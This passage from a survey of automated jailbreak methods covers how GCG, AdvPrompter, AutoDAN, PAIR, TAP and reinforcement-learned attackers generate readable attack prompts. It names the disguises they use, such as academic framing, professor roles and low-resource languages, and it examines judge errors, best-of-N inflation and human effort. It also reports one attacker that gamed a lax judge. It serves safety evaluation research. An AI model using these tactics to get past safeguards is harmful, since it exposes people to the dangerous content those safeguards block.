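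The perplexity figures come from Llama-2-7B, which was also used to compute the penalty and was the attacker's starting point. A low score therefore shows that the training met its objective. It is weaker evidence that the suffixes would score well under another model, and even weaker evidence that a person would find them natural.

Unlike gibberish, a readable suffix can change what the request means. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the request asked for help with cyberbullying, and the suffix turned it into a request for a list of phrases to watch out for. The target answered with advice on preventing bullying. The judge checked replies against a list of refusal phrases, so it counted this one as a success. When GPT-4 graded the replies with a stricter rubric, AdvPrompter's score within ten tries on Vicuna-7B fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. The order of the methods stayed the same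 for ten tries, but on the first try against Mistral, AdvPrompter dropped from first place to second, behind GCG, although the paper reports that the order didn't change.

By the paper's own account, the trained attacker writes a suffix in one to two seconds, whereas GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu needed over 20 minutes to fit a suffix to a single request. Training the attacker against a 7-billion-parameter target took about 16 hours on two A100 graphics processors, so it saves time overall after roughly 45 requests. But the older methods could also spend about six hours finding one suffix for all requests, which anyone could then attach to a new request without further computation.

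### Starting from jailbreaks that people wrote

The program that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe in *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models* starts with readable text instead of having to discover it. It uses a language model to reword a hand-written jailbreak of the "Do Anything Now" kind many times, then evolves the versions as a population.

In each generation, the program scores every prompt by how probable it makes the agreeable opening, the same quantity that GCG optimises. It keeps the best prompts unchanged and replaces the rest with new ones, which it makes by exchanging sentences between high-scoring prompts, replacing words with near-synonyms that have appeared in high-scoring prompts, and having a language model rephrase some of the results. It repeats this process until a prompt works or the budget runs out. The method uses no gradients,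 but it needs the target's probabilities to compare two prompts that both fail.

This score does not reward readability. The prompts stay readable because they start out readable and every change is either small or made by a language model. They also keep the other features of the original prompt, so a long role-play will evolve into another long role-play whose purpose is just as easy to see.

The starting text also limits what the search can find. Zhu and colleagues point out that people often post successful jailbreaks online, where providers can find and block them. A reworded jailbreak gets past a filter that looks for exact matches, but a classifier trained on similar jailbreaks may still recognise it. Evolving known jailbreaks is therefore a sensible way for a developer to check whether an earlier fix covers more than the original wording, but it is less suited to finding tactics that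 nobody has tried.

Other programs use more human-written text. Paulus and colleagues mention one that collects jailbreak templates from the internet and alters them for each request. Another trains an attacker model on a partly hand-made collection of adversarial prompts. Paulus and colleagues also note in passing that their own program, AdvPrompter, could start from hand-written examples. The human work in such methods is easy to overlook because people did it earlier, for their own reasons, and posted it for free.

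AutoDAN-Zhu found similar tactics without templates or examples of jailbreaks, but it still relied on human writing. Its fluency term comes from a language model that learned from human text which sentences are probable.

### Letting a language model write the whole prompt

The simplest way to get readable prompts is to ask a language model to write them, as PAIR does. PAIR's loop doesn't measure or reward fluency. Its prompts are readable because chat models write readable text, and the tactics in them come from the instructions that Chao and colleagues wrote for the attacker model.

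Each PAIR conversation follows a single line of attempts, so a bad early idea can waste the whole conversation. The attacker can also drift off the subject and write a prompt that the target answers only because it no longer asks for anything harmful. *Tree of Attacks* (TAP; Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each prompt kept from the previous round, so the search branches. An evaluator, another language model, discards the variations that no longer ask for the original content. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

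The relevance check runs before the target sees the prompt, so it saves queries as well as preventing false successes. AdvPrompter has no equivalent check, so its suffix on cyberbullying could be mistaken for a jailbreak. A GCG suffix of random-looking tokens is much less likely to turn one request into another. Any method that produces meaningful text has to guard against this change, and a perplexity score can't detect it because the altered request is just as fluent.

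PAIR and TAP need neither training nor access to probabilities, so they work on any chat product. But they start over with each new request, because the attacker model does not learn from earlier successes. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more frequent, lets the attacker model keep what it has learned.

### Rewarding the attacker, and why it repeats itself

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the attacker that put the word "invisible" into 78% of its questions.

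Such a collapse is normal when the reward depends only on success and doesn't penalize repetition. The program learns from the prompts it samples. If one phrase works early on, training makes it more frequent, so it appears in more samples and earns more rewards, which makes it more frequent still. Other prompts might work equally well, but the program stops producing them and so can't learn whether they work.

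The usual remedy is to penalise the attacker for moving away from the language model it started as. Training then maximises

E[*r*(*x*)] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for prompt *x*, π is the trained attacker, π₀ is the original model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second. The ideal solution gives each prompt a probability proportional to π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β). Take two prompts that were equally probable at first, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. With β = 1, the successful one ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other. With β = 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as probable.

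This penalty has much of the same effect as λ in AdvPrompter. KL(π, π₀) is the average improbability of the attacker's prompts under the original model, minus the attacker's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. The penalty therefore discourages text that is unlikely under the original model and rewards variety. If β is large enough, the attacker's prompts tend to stay readable even when readability is not an explicit goal.

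In the ideal solution, two equally successful prompts keep their original proportions. Training on samples often fails to reach that solution, so later researchers rewarded variety directly. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker extra reward for prompts that differed from its earlier ones in wording and in meaning. How well such a bonus works depends on how it measures difference, and an attacker can satisfy many measures by changing the topic while keeping the same trick.

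In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the task to prevent this. A language model first writes a large and varied set of goals, each with its own criteria for success. The attacker then learns to pursue whichever goal it receives. It writes several attacks in a row and gets a higher reward when a new one differs in style from the earlier ones. The list of goals already varies the subjects, so the style reward can be used to vary the tactics.

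Diversity rewards don't help when the attacker has no successes to learn from. Paulus and colleagues tried reinforcement learning before settling on AdvPrompter's alternating scheme. The attacker learned to break the target when trained on one harmful request, but its success rate didn't improve when it trained on the full set. They blame the number of choices (about 32,000 possible tokens at every step) and the rarity of rewards, since most suffixes fail.

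### A general-purpose attacker, April 2026

By 2026, attacker models could follow detailed instructions, and developers of frontier models were using trained attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, before releasing their models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) set out to train one small model at NVIDIA that could generate attacks for any goal a person describes in a sentence, including goals it hadn't been trained on.

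In their pipeline, a large language model, Qwen3-235B, lists 100 concrete examples of each goal and 20 ways to disguise the request, and writes five yes-or-no questions for the judge. A template combines the goal, one example and one disguise into an instruction that presents the task as help for a security engineer. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, writes a prompt from this instruction, the target replies, and the judge answers the questions. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 if the program can't extract a prompt from its output.

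The best attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on the kinds of goals used in training, mostly insults, slurs and other toxic content, compared with 33.9% for the same model before training. Its success rate on new goals, such as getting the target to write malware or recommend software packages that don't exist, rose from 20.9% to 29.4%. An attacker trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals. These averages include some new goals on which every attacker scored zero, because the generated instructions had changed the goal so much that the final check tested for something else.

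Padmakumar and colleagues describe the prompts as complex. The prompts assign the target a role, give it detailed instructions about the content and format of its reply, and usually follow the suggested disguise. Earlier attackers from the same project were each trained on one goal, with a fixed pattern-matching program as the judge. They wrote simpler prompts and sometimes exploited the judge. The judge for malware only checked whether the reply contained code, so that attacker learned to ask for a script "for security purposes", a readable prompt that reveals no failure worth fixing.

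The paper measures how similar the successful prompts are by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The trained attackers' prompts were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, but the more successful trained attackers produced more varied prompts. In one setting, adding a reward for differing from the untrained model's prompts improved variety and success on new goals but slightly reduced success on familiar ones. When the team added this reward to their best setting, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. They had weighted the two rewards equally and lacked the computing budget to try other proportions.

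This work assumes that its attack prompts are readable. The reward checks the output's format, but nonsense in the right field would pass that check. The paper reports success rates without perplexity scores or human ratings. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker that starts as a fluent chat model, and the printed examples are clear English. But one suggested disguise is writing in a less common language, and according to the paper, some attacks do this. Such a prompt may be fluent but still unreadable to the developer who has to fix the failure.

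### A curriculum of weakened targets, October 2026

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, worked on the problem that had made reinforcement learning fail in the AdvPrompter experiments. Their training method samples a group of prompts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the target refuses every prompt, all the scores are zero and the attacker learns nothing. For training on single requests, they chose requests about chemical weapons, explosives and drugs that made this outcome very likely. Before reinforcement learning, an attacker they had fine-tuned to stop refusing the task failed in all of its attempts, about 5,100 per request.

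Their solution is to start with an easier target. They fine-tune a copy of the target until it rarely refuses, and record the change in its weights, Δ*W*. They can then build targets of intermediate difficulty by adding only part of that change to the original weights *W*₀:

*W* = *W*₀ + αΔ*W*.

The attacker first trains against the version of the target model with α = 1. Each time its prompts reach an average score of 60 out of 100, the program lowers α by 0.2, so after five steps the attacker trains against the original model. When the program used only two larger steps instead, all three training runs reached the original model and then failed against it.

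The main alternative, the propensity bound, keeps one weakened model throughout. It samples a reply from that model, scores it, and corrects the score by how much less probable the reply is under the original target:

reward = λ*S* + log *p*(reply) − log *q*(reply),

where *S* is the judge's score, *p* is the original target, *q* is the weakened one, and λ is a weight unrelated to AdvPrompter's. The attacker can thus make progress before the original target has ever complied.

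When an attacker trained on one request at a time, the curriculum had a higher average success rate than the propensity bound in all twelve combinations of request and target. The curriculum's success per attempt ranged from under 1% to 50% on Google's Gemma 4 31B and from 26% to 61% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The propensity bound almost always failed, often because the attacker kept refusing to write attacks. When attackers trained on eight requests together, the propensity bound did better. On 39 requests they hadn't seen, it succeeded in 60.0% of attempts on Gemma, compared with 44.2% for the curriculum. The figures for gpt-oss-120b are probably somewhat high, because the same model served as the judge, and the five other judges the team tried were all stricter with its replies.

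The successful prompts that Burzyński and colleagues inspected look like something a person might write. Separately trained attackers converged on similar tactics. They address the target as a professor, tutor or scientific expert, and present the request as coursework, academic research or quality control, where a thorough answer would be normal. In one training run that the team followed closely, the prompts began as openly adversarial scenarios and became academic and educational as the targets got closer to the original.

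If that run is typical, a target's refusals push the attacker towards prompts that look more innocent. The rules of the experiment may have had the same effect. A second judge reads each prompt and sets the reward to zero if it breaks any of six rules. For instance, a prompt may not ask for fiction or jokes, or contain part of the answer. Without fiction, an academic setting is one of the more obvious disguises left. The attacker's instructions also list what the reply must contain to score well, which probably explains why so many prompts ask for detailed technical answers.

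None of the six rules concerns fluency, and the published results include no measure of readability. The prompts stay close to ordinary prose because the attacker starts as a chat model and is penalized for moving away from that model. When Burzyński and colleagues removed the penalty, the scores stayed about as high, but in two of three runs the attacker's entropy fell almost to zero, so it was writing nearly the same prompt every time. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the loss of variety, and could miss a loss of readability in the same way.

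## What it means for a readable prompt to work

Every method described so far needs a test of whether the target model failed. GCG and AdvPrompter test whether the reply opens by agreeing to the request, and most trained attackers are rewarded when a judge decides that the target failed. If the test is too easy, the method will find prompts that pass it without getting anything harmful from the target.

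### Refusing, complying and helping

A reply can count as a success for the attacker in three senses.

- It *does not refuse*, meaning that it contains no apology or stock refusal.
- It *complies*, meaning that it stays on topic and does what the request asked.
- It *helps*, meaning that it gives someone who wants to do harm something they can use.

A reply that doesn't refuse may still be worthless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open models. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when replies were checked against a list of refusal phrases, but on only 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing they were. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the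 request back into English. A phrase list can also miss successes, because a reply may apologise and then help. Prompts that used persuasion techniques on Vicuna scored 92% by the phrase list and 100% by the language model's grading.

A model can also comply with a request without helping the user. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The model did roughly what the user asked, but the headline would deceive nobody. In their own labelling, the standard depended on the request. They counted steps towards a weapon or a hack even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to cause harm. Few researchers make this choice openly. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most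 of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

Applying a definition also takes knowledge of the subject. An annotator who programs can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### StrongREJECT and the inflated scores

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that many jailbreak papers had the same problem, and built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, to measure it. It has 313 requests that the major models of the time refused and whose answers a person can check. A language model decides whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After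 rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75. The formula comes closer to measuring help than a phrase list does, but a wrong answer can still score higher for being convincing.

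To check the scores, five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers converted these ratings to a 0–1 scale as well. On average, the phrase list overestimated the harm by 0.48 and PAIR's judge instructions overestimated it by 0.15. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both off by only about 0.01.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the inflation. Jailbreaks tend to make the target less capable, and a judge that only looks for refusals misses this loss of quality. They sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model without refusal training, so any difference in its answers had to come from the prompt's effect on their quality. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models refusing tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also scored lower on harmless exam questions when the researchers rewrote them in the style of these jailbreaks.

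A target that has to decode a question or see past gibberish has more chances to misunderstand it, which is a better argument for readable prompts than most in the literature. Of the 37 methods that Souly and colleagues ran on three models from 2023 and 2024, the most effective were PAIR and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. Both use a language model to write readable prompts. GCG worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Readability can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the 37 methods scored poorly and far from all of them produce gibberish.

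### How well judges agree with people

Wan and colleagues compared judges on the same replies, so that any difference in results came from the judging. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 replies from Llama-2 and Llama-3 to GCG prompts and found 48 successes. The table compares four common judges with those labels.

| Judge | Real successes found (of 48) | False alarms | Share of reported successes that were false |
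|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 41 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 78% |

OpenAI's moderation filter reported 58 successes, closer to the true total than the other three judges, but more than three quarters of them were false. It scores the reply without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A judge's success rate can therefore be nearly right even when most of the replies it counted as successes were not. The errors also affected which model looked safer. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), the moderation filter rated Llama-2 less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%), and the human labels showed little difference.

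For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models, kept the replies that StrongREJECT's smaller, fine-tuned judge scored above 0.5, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its remark that replies became rarer as the harm rating rose fits the counts. The labellers weren't especially strict, since they counted malicious code that wouldn't run as harmful if the model had tried to comply. Four other judges classified a balanced selection of these replies and, on average, did only slightly better than chance.

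This result shows that a second judge is bad at catching the first one's false alarms, which matters for anyone who hopes to replace human checking with more judges. It doesn't show that judges usually perform no better than chance, because the sample leaves out every reply that the first judge had passed as harmless. Most of those were refusals or irrelevant text that other judges would probably have classified correctly too.

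Other judges have mostly agreed with human reviewers. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) used a majority vote of three language models, and human annotators confirmed 94.2% of the successes it flagged. *RedDarwin* (2026) tested automated attacks on frontier models. Two people each checked the same 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of them. They confirmed 42 and 44 of the 47 successes the judge had counted.

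The share of reported successes that are real probably depends on the judge, the target and the attack, all of which differed between these studies. It also depends on how often the attack works.

### What judge errors do to a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of true successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it miscounts as successes, then on average

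reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose a judge catches 95% of true successes and miscounts 10% of failures.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 9% |

The judge has the same error rates in all three rows. When the true rate is 50%, the reported rate is nearly right. When the true rate is 1%, more than nine in ten of the successes it reports are false, because there are 99 failures it could miscount for every real success. If a developer cut the true rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 18.5% to 10.9%. Developers therefore have more need of someone to check what the judge has flagged as their targets get stronger.

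These error rates are realistic. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled conversations from automated attacks. Measured against their labels on the 279 usable conversations, the judge had a false-alarm rate of about 12% and a miss rate of about 15%. Even *RedDarwin*'s judge counted 5% to 9% of failed attacks as successes, depending on whose labels one uses. If it made errors at the same rate on a target with a true success rate of 1%, about 85% to 90% of its reported successes would be false. This estimate rests on a handful of replies, and the false-alarm rate may fall as targets improve, since a plain refusal is easy to judge. A target that gives cautious partial answers could raise it.

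In principle, a researcher can work backwards from the reported rate:

*a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

At low success rates this needs a very accurate value of *f*. In the last row of the table, if *f* were 9% instead of 10%, a reported rate of 10.9% would mean a true rate of about 2% instead of 1%. People would have to label about 3,500 failures to estimate *f* to within one percentage point. It takes much less work to have them read a sample of the flagged replies and multiply the reported rate by the share they confirm, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. When the true rate is 1%, that gives 0.95%. This method leaves out successes that the judge missed, so it works badly when the judge misses many.

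Someone also has to repeat the check for new targets and attacks, because a judge's errors vary with both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on two targets have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's replies correctly. The measured success rates are 60% for one target and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly missed successes on the second. They also cite a study in which judges often misclassified a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models.

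The same problem affects comparisons between readable and unreadable attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may confuse the target into producing odd replies that a judge wrongly scores as successful attacks. If so, an inaccurate judge would make gibberish look more effective than it is, and readable prompts look worse by comparison.

Several research teams try to reduce errors by collecting more verdicts on each reply. Because one judge may give different verdicts on the same reply, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns "harmful" every time it is asked. This removes errors due to chance but keeps those that the judge makes consistently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses five judge models from different companies and requires four of them to agree. One model on an earlier panel of three confirmed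 99% to 100% of the flagged replies, so its vote added almost no information. Panels help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes, and the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that judges make many of the same ones.

### Trying until something works

Most automated attacks get many tries at each request, and the usual success rate counts a request if any try succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

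1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A prompt that works 2% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 150 tries. In such a case, the program discards nearly all the replies and reports the one that passed the judge's check. People who pick the best of many outputs call this curation, and here the program does it automatically.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, then after 150 tries it will have reported a false success on 78% of the requests that the target never answered. A judge that is good enough for single replies may therefore be useless for picking the best of 150. Best-of-N is an attack that makes small random changes to a request and may try up to 10,000 versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of its apparent success came from false positives. The risk is greater when an attack uses the judge's score to steer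 its search, because the search can then exploit the judge's errors. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 avoids this by steering with one judge and confirming successes with others.

Real tries are rarely independent, and some requests are harder than others. Suppose a prompt works 4% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest. Its average is again 2% per try, but after 150 tries it will have succeeded on about 50% of requests, rather than the 95% expected if every request had a 2% chance per try. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 altered versions of each request on small open models and explained the results by modeling the target's resistance as varying between requests. Predicting success over many tries therefore requires knowing how the success rate per try varies between requests, as well as its average.

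A harmful request can succeed through repetition alone, without any adversarial prompt. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each. On a single try, no request succeeded by any of their three measures. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT-style judge. One researcher read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% by sampling 50 replies to each request at a setting that makes the output more random. In a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about as many tries and a different judge, the best method scored 88% and most others scored less than 60%. Llama-2 dates from 2023, but a new attack that uses many tries should still be compared with the plain request repeated equally often.

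The 83% is itself hard to interpret, because some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

### Why success rates rarely compare across papers

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates have to describe comparable things, including the kinds of request, the number of tries and the definition of success, and each rate has to be a valid measurement of what it describes. Many published comparisons don't meet the first condition. One paper reported 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same target, but Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request while GCG sampled one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

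Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request scored 64% on Vicuna with up to 25 tries, while DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, scored 32% with one. When both had at most five tries, DeepInception scored 66% and the rephrasing attack scored 16%. The rephrasing attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole change.

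Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, also identify small datasets and inconsistent methods as problems, and argue that these can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. A comparison within one paper is more reliable if every method gets the same requests, number of tries and judge. Most comparisons between papers show little more than that both attacks sometimes work.

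### Readable prompts on current models

In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, tested six models on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The results appeared in November in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). People wrote all the prompts, each a single message, using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. This standard is close to the third sense of success, real help.

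The most vulnerable model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. Prompts written by people can therefore still get harmful help from some current models, but a single message seldom works on the most resistant ones.

Judge errors would affect these figures very differently. If the judge had the error rates of the worked example above, the true rate would be 40% instead of 44%, and the conclusion would still hold. For the two best models, a rate below 1% means the judge flagged at most 18 of 1,849 replies, so it can't have raised many false alarms. But if only a few of those 18 were real successes, the true rate would be several times lower, and if the judge missed some successes, it could be higher. A person could check the 18 replies in an afternoon, but finding missed successes would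 mean reading a large sample of the other 1,831.

Oathout and colleagues also describe a fuller scoring method than this test's single verdict. Graders score the request before they see the reply, because a more dangerous reply makes the request look more malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to doing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. A judge that reads only the reply, like the moderation filter, can't make this distinction.

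A low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a model never fails. Kaur (2026), who works for the security company APIsec, calculates how weak in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model fails on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts without a failure hardly helps to determine which, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. For rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that separate unsafe models from safe ones more sharply. If a search for jailbreaks broke 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed search would be as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example is a good argument for automated attackers, which can adapt to the target. However, if an attacker breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, the developer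 can't use its results to tell them apart, no matter how high its success rate is.

People wrote all the prompts in Scale's test, so it can't show how well automated prompts work. It also didn't cover multi-turn conversations or models working as coding agents. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as agents because attackers use them that way.

The evidence on automated prompts is more favourable to the attacker. The academic-sounding requests from Burzyński and colleagues' attackers often succeeded, though only language models judged the replies. In *RedDarwin*, the two annotators confirmed that more than 40 of the 100 sampled replies were real successes, so judge error alone doesn't explain the results of automated attacks on frontier models. That share describes only the sample, so it doesn't show how often the attack works on any particular model. The annotators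 also judged only the replies, not how readable the prompts were.

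## Where people enter an automated pipeline, and what "minimal" could mean

When a program writes the prompts, people still decide which harms to test for, choose the requests, supply tactics, instruct the attacker model, check the judge and repair the failures the attacker finds. Papers use the word "automated" for methods that need very different amounts of this work.

### The jobs along the pipeline

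| Stage | What people do | When the work comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Decide which kinds of harm to look for | A new product, law or kind of misuse appears |
| Test requests | Write or choose requests that the target should refuse | A category is added, or every target refuses the old requests |
| Seeds and tactics | Supply example prompts or ways to disguise a request | Developers fix the known tactics |
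| Attacker instructions | Tell the attacker model its task, limits and output format | The attacker model or the kind of target changes |
| Training data | Collect or approve examples for training an attacker or judge | The team trains a new one |
| Judge rules | Define success and compare the judge with human labels | Targets or attacks change |
| Curation | Choose, edit or discard prompts and results | Every run, unless a program applies a rule |
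| Checking findings | Read what the judge flagged | Every finding, or a sample of them |
| Repair | Decide whether a failure matters and change the target | Every new kind of failure |

Most work on categories, requests, tactics, instructions and training data is fixed, meaning that a team does it once regardless of how many attacks it then runs. Checking findings and repairing failures are recurring work. Judge rules fall in between, because the rules may last for years but the comparison with human labels goes out of date with each new target. As the last column shows, fixed work can also need repeating when circumstances change, but not because the program has run more attacks.

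An early method shows how little human work a pipeline can need. In *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks from earlier research and public websites and wrote an explanation of each. A program then gave GPT-3.5 three of these at random, and GPT-3.5 wrote a new prompt and explanation. The program sent the prompt to a target model, and GPT-3.5 scored the reply for harm from 0 to 10. Prompts whose replies scored above 5 joined the collection, from which the program drew its next examples. The largest published set has 1,600 prompts. On GPT-3.5, the replies to a smaller set of 240 had an average harm score of 8.70, compared with 5.41 for a set that researchers had written by hand. The comparison is old, and it is weak because GPT-3.5 wrote the generated prompts, answered them and graded the answers.

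Deng and colleagues called their method "semi-automatic", although nobody had to work on the prompts by hand once people had collected and explained the first examples. Several later papers use "automated" for methods that start from human tactics in much the same way, so readers can infer little from the label about how much human work a method needs.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

A claim that a method needs minimal human involvement could mean any of four things.

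- *No human authors*: no person writes or edits the prompts that reach the target.
- *Unattended*: no person intervenes between the start and the end of a run.
- *Few hours*: people spend little time on the whole process, from choosing categories to repairing failures.
- *From scratch*: the method doesn't depend on prompts, tactics or labels that people made earlier.

A method can meet some of these standards and fail the others. A developer can run StrongREJECT's 313 requests against a new model overnight, unattended and with few hours of human work, but people wrote most of the requests. PAIR runs unattended and no person writes its prompts, but its researchers supplied the tactics in its attacker's instructions. A company could also spend a year and thousands of hours of human work building and checking an attacker that then runs unattended and writes every prompt itself.

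The right standard depends on what someone wants to conclude. A company planning its budget needs to know how many hours people spend. Someone who hopes that programs will find failures nobody has thought of should care more about whether a method works from scratch, because a program that starts from known tactics may mostly find variations on them. Showing that no human wrote the prompts proves the least, because writing prompts is only one of the jobs in the table and people can move their effort to the others.

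No current method works strictly from scratch, because language models learn from human text. But a model trained on internet text and given a one-line task depends on people less directly than a program that rewords stored jailbreaks. A method can also require only a few hours of work from the team that runs it while depending on years of other people's work.

### AutoRed: no list of requests

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, object that most automated methods start from a list of harmful requests and produce prompts that stay close to it. Instead of using such a list, their program gives the attacker model a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and asks for a one-line question from that person's point of view that might draw a harmful reply. The rest of the process has three steps.

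1. The program sends 50,000 questions to six small open models. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judges the replies, and each question gets one point for every model that gave a harmful one.
2. The researchers fine-tune another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the question alone, so that the program no longer has to query the targets.
3. The attacker writes many more questions. The program keeps those that the verifier scores 5 or 6 and returns weak ones to the attacker for improvement.

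This produced 820 "Hard" questions with a score of 6 and 6,342 "Medium" ones with a score of 5. In tests on larger models from 2024, Llama Guard 2 classified GPT-4o's replies to 81.8% of the Hard questions as harmful, compared with 43.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Nobody therefore writes AutoRed's questions by hand, and its loop can run unattended, but it relies on existing material and on setup by the researchers. The personas come from a public collection that language models derived from web text, and they serve much the same purpose as seeds in other pipelines. With personas, 373 of 100,000 questions scored 5 or 6, compared with 26 without them. The researchers also wrote the attacker's instructions, and the version for improving weak questions includes an example of a bad question and a good one. They also had to find a model that would carry out the attacker's task. In one comparison,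 Mistral 7B produced 4,512 high-scoring questions and Llama 3 8B produced none, probably because Llama's safety training was stronger.

When a method starts from a request that someone has already classed as harmful, the judge can also check whether the reply fulfils that request. AutoRed has no such list of requests, so whether a reply counts as harmful depends entirely on Llama Guard 2. In one of the paper's examples, a dog owner asks for home remedies to replace antibiotics. In another, an engineer asks about security flaws in satellite communication, and GPT-4o replies with a list of flaws and a solution for each. Many developers wouldn't regard either answer as a failure.

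Diao and colleagues asked the eight larger models whether the Hard questions might lead to a risky reply, and six of the models flagged fewer than 20%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the harm is well hidden, but the rates would also be low if many of the questions contained little harm. GPT-4o's results support the researchers' explanation, since it flagged 70% of the Hard questions, including many that it then answered.

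People can settle such questions by reading the replies, and three experts did so for 200 entries from AutoRed and 200 from ReNeLLM, another automated method. The researchers treated the experts' majority vote as the truth and measured Llama Guard 2 against it by F1 score, which is 1 for a judge that catches every harmful reply without a false alarm. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.83 on AutoRed and 0.75 on ReNeLLM, better than the five other judges they tried. The experts gave 1,200 verdicts in total. Checking all of the roughly 7,000 AutoRed entries the same way would have taken about 21,500, and the paper calls a full manual check "prohibitively expensive". The experts worked from Llama Guard's own guidelines, so their labels show how well the classifier applies its rules, but not whether a particular developer would want those rules.

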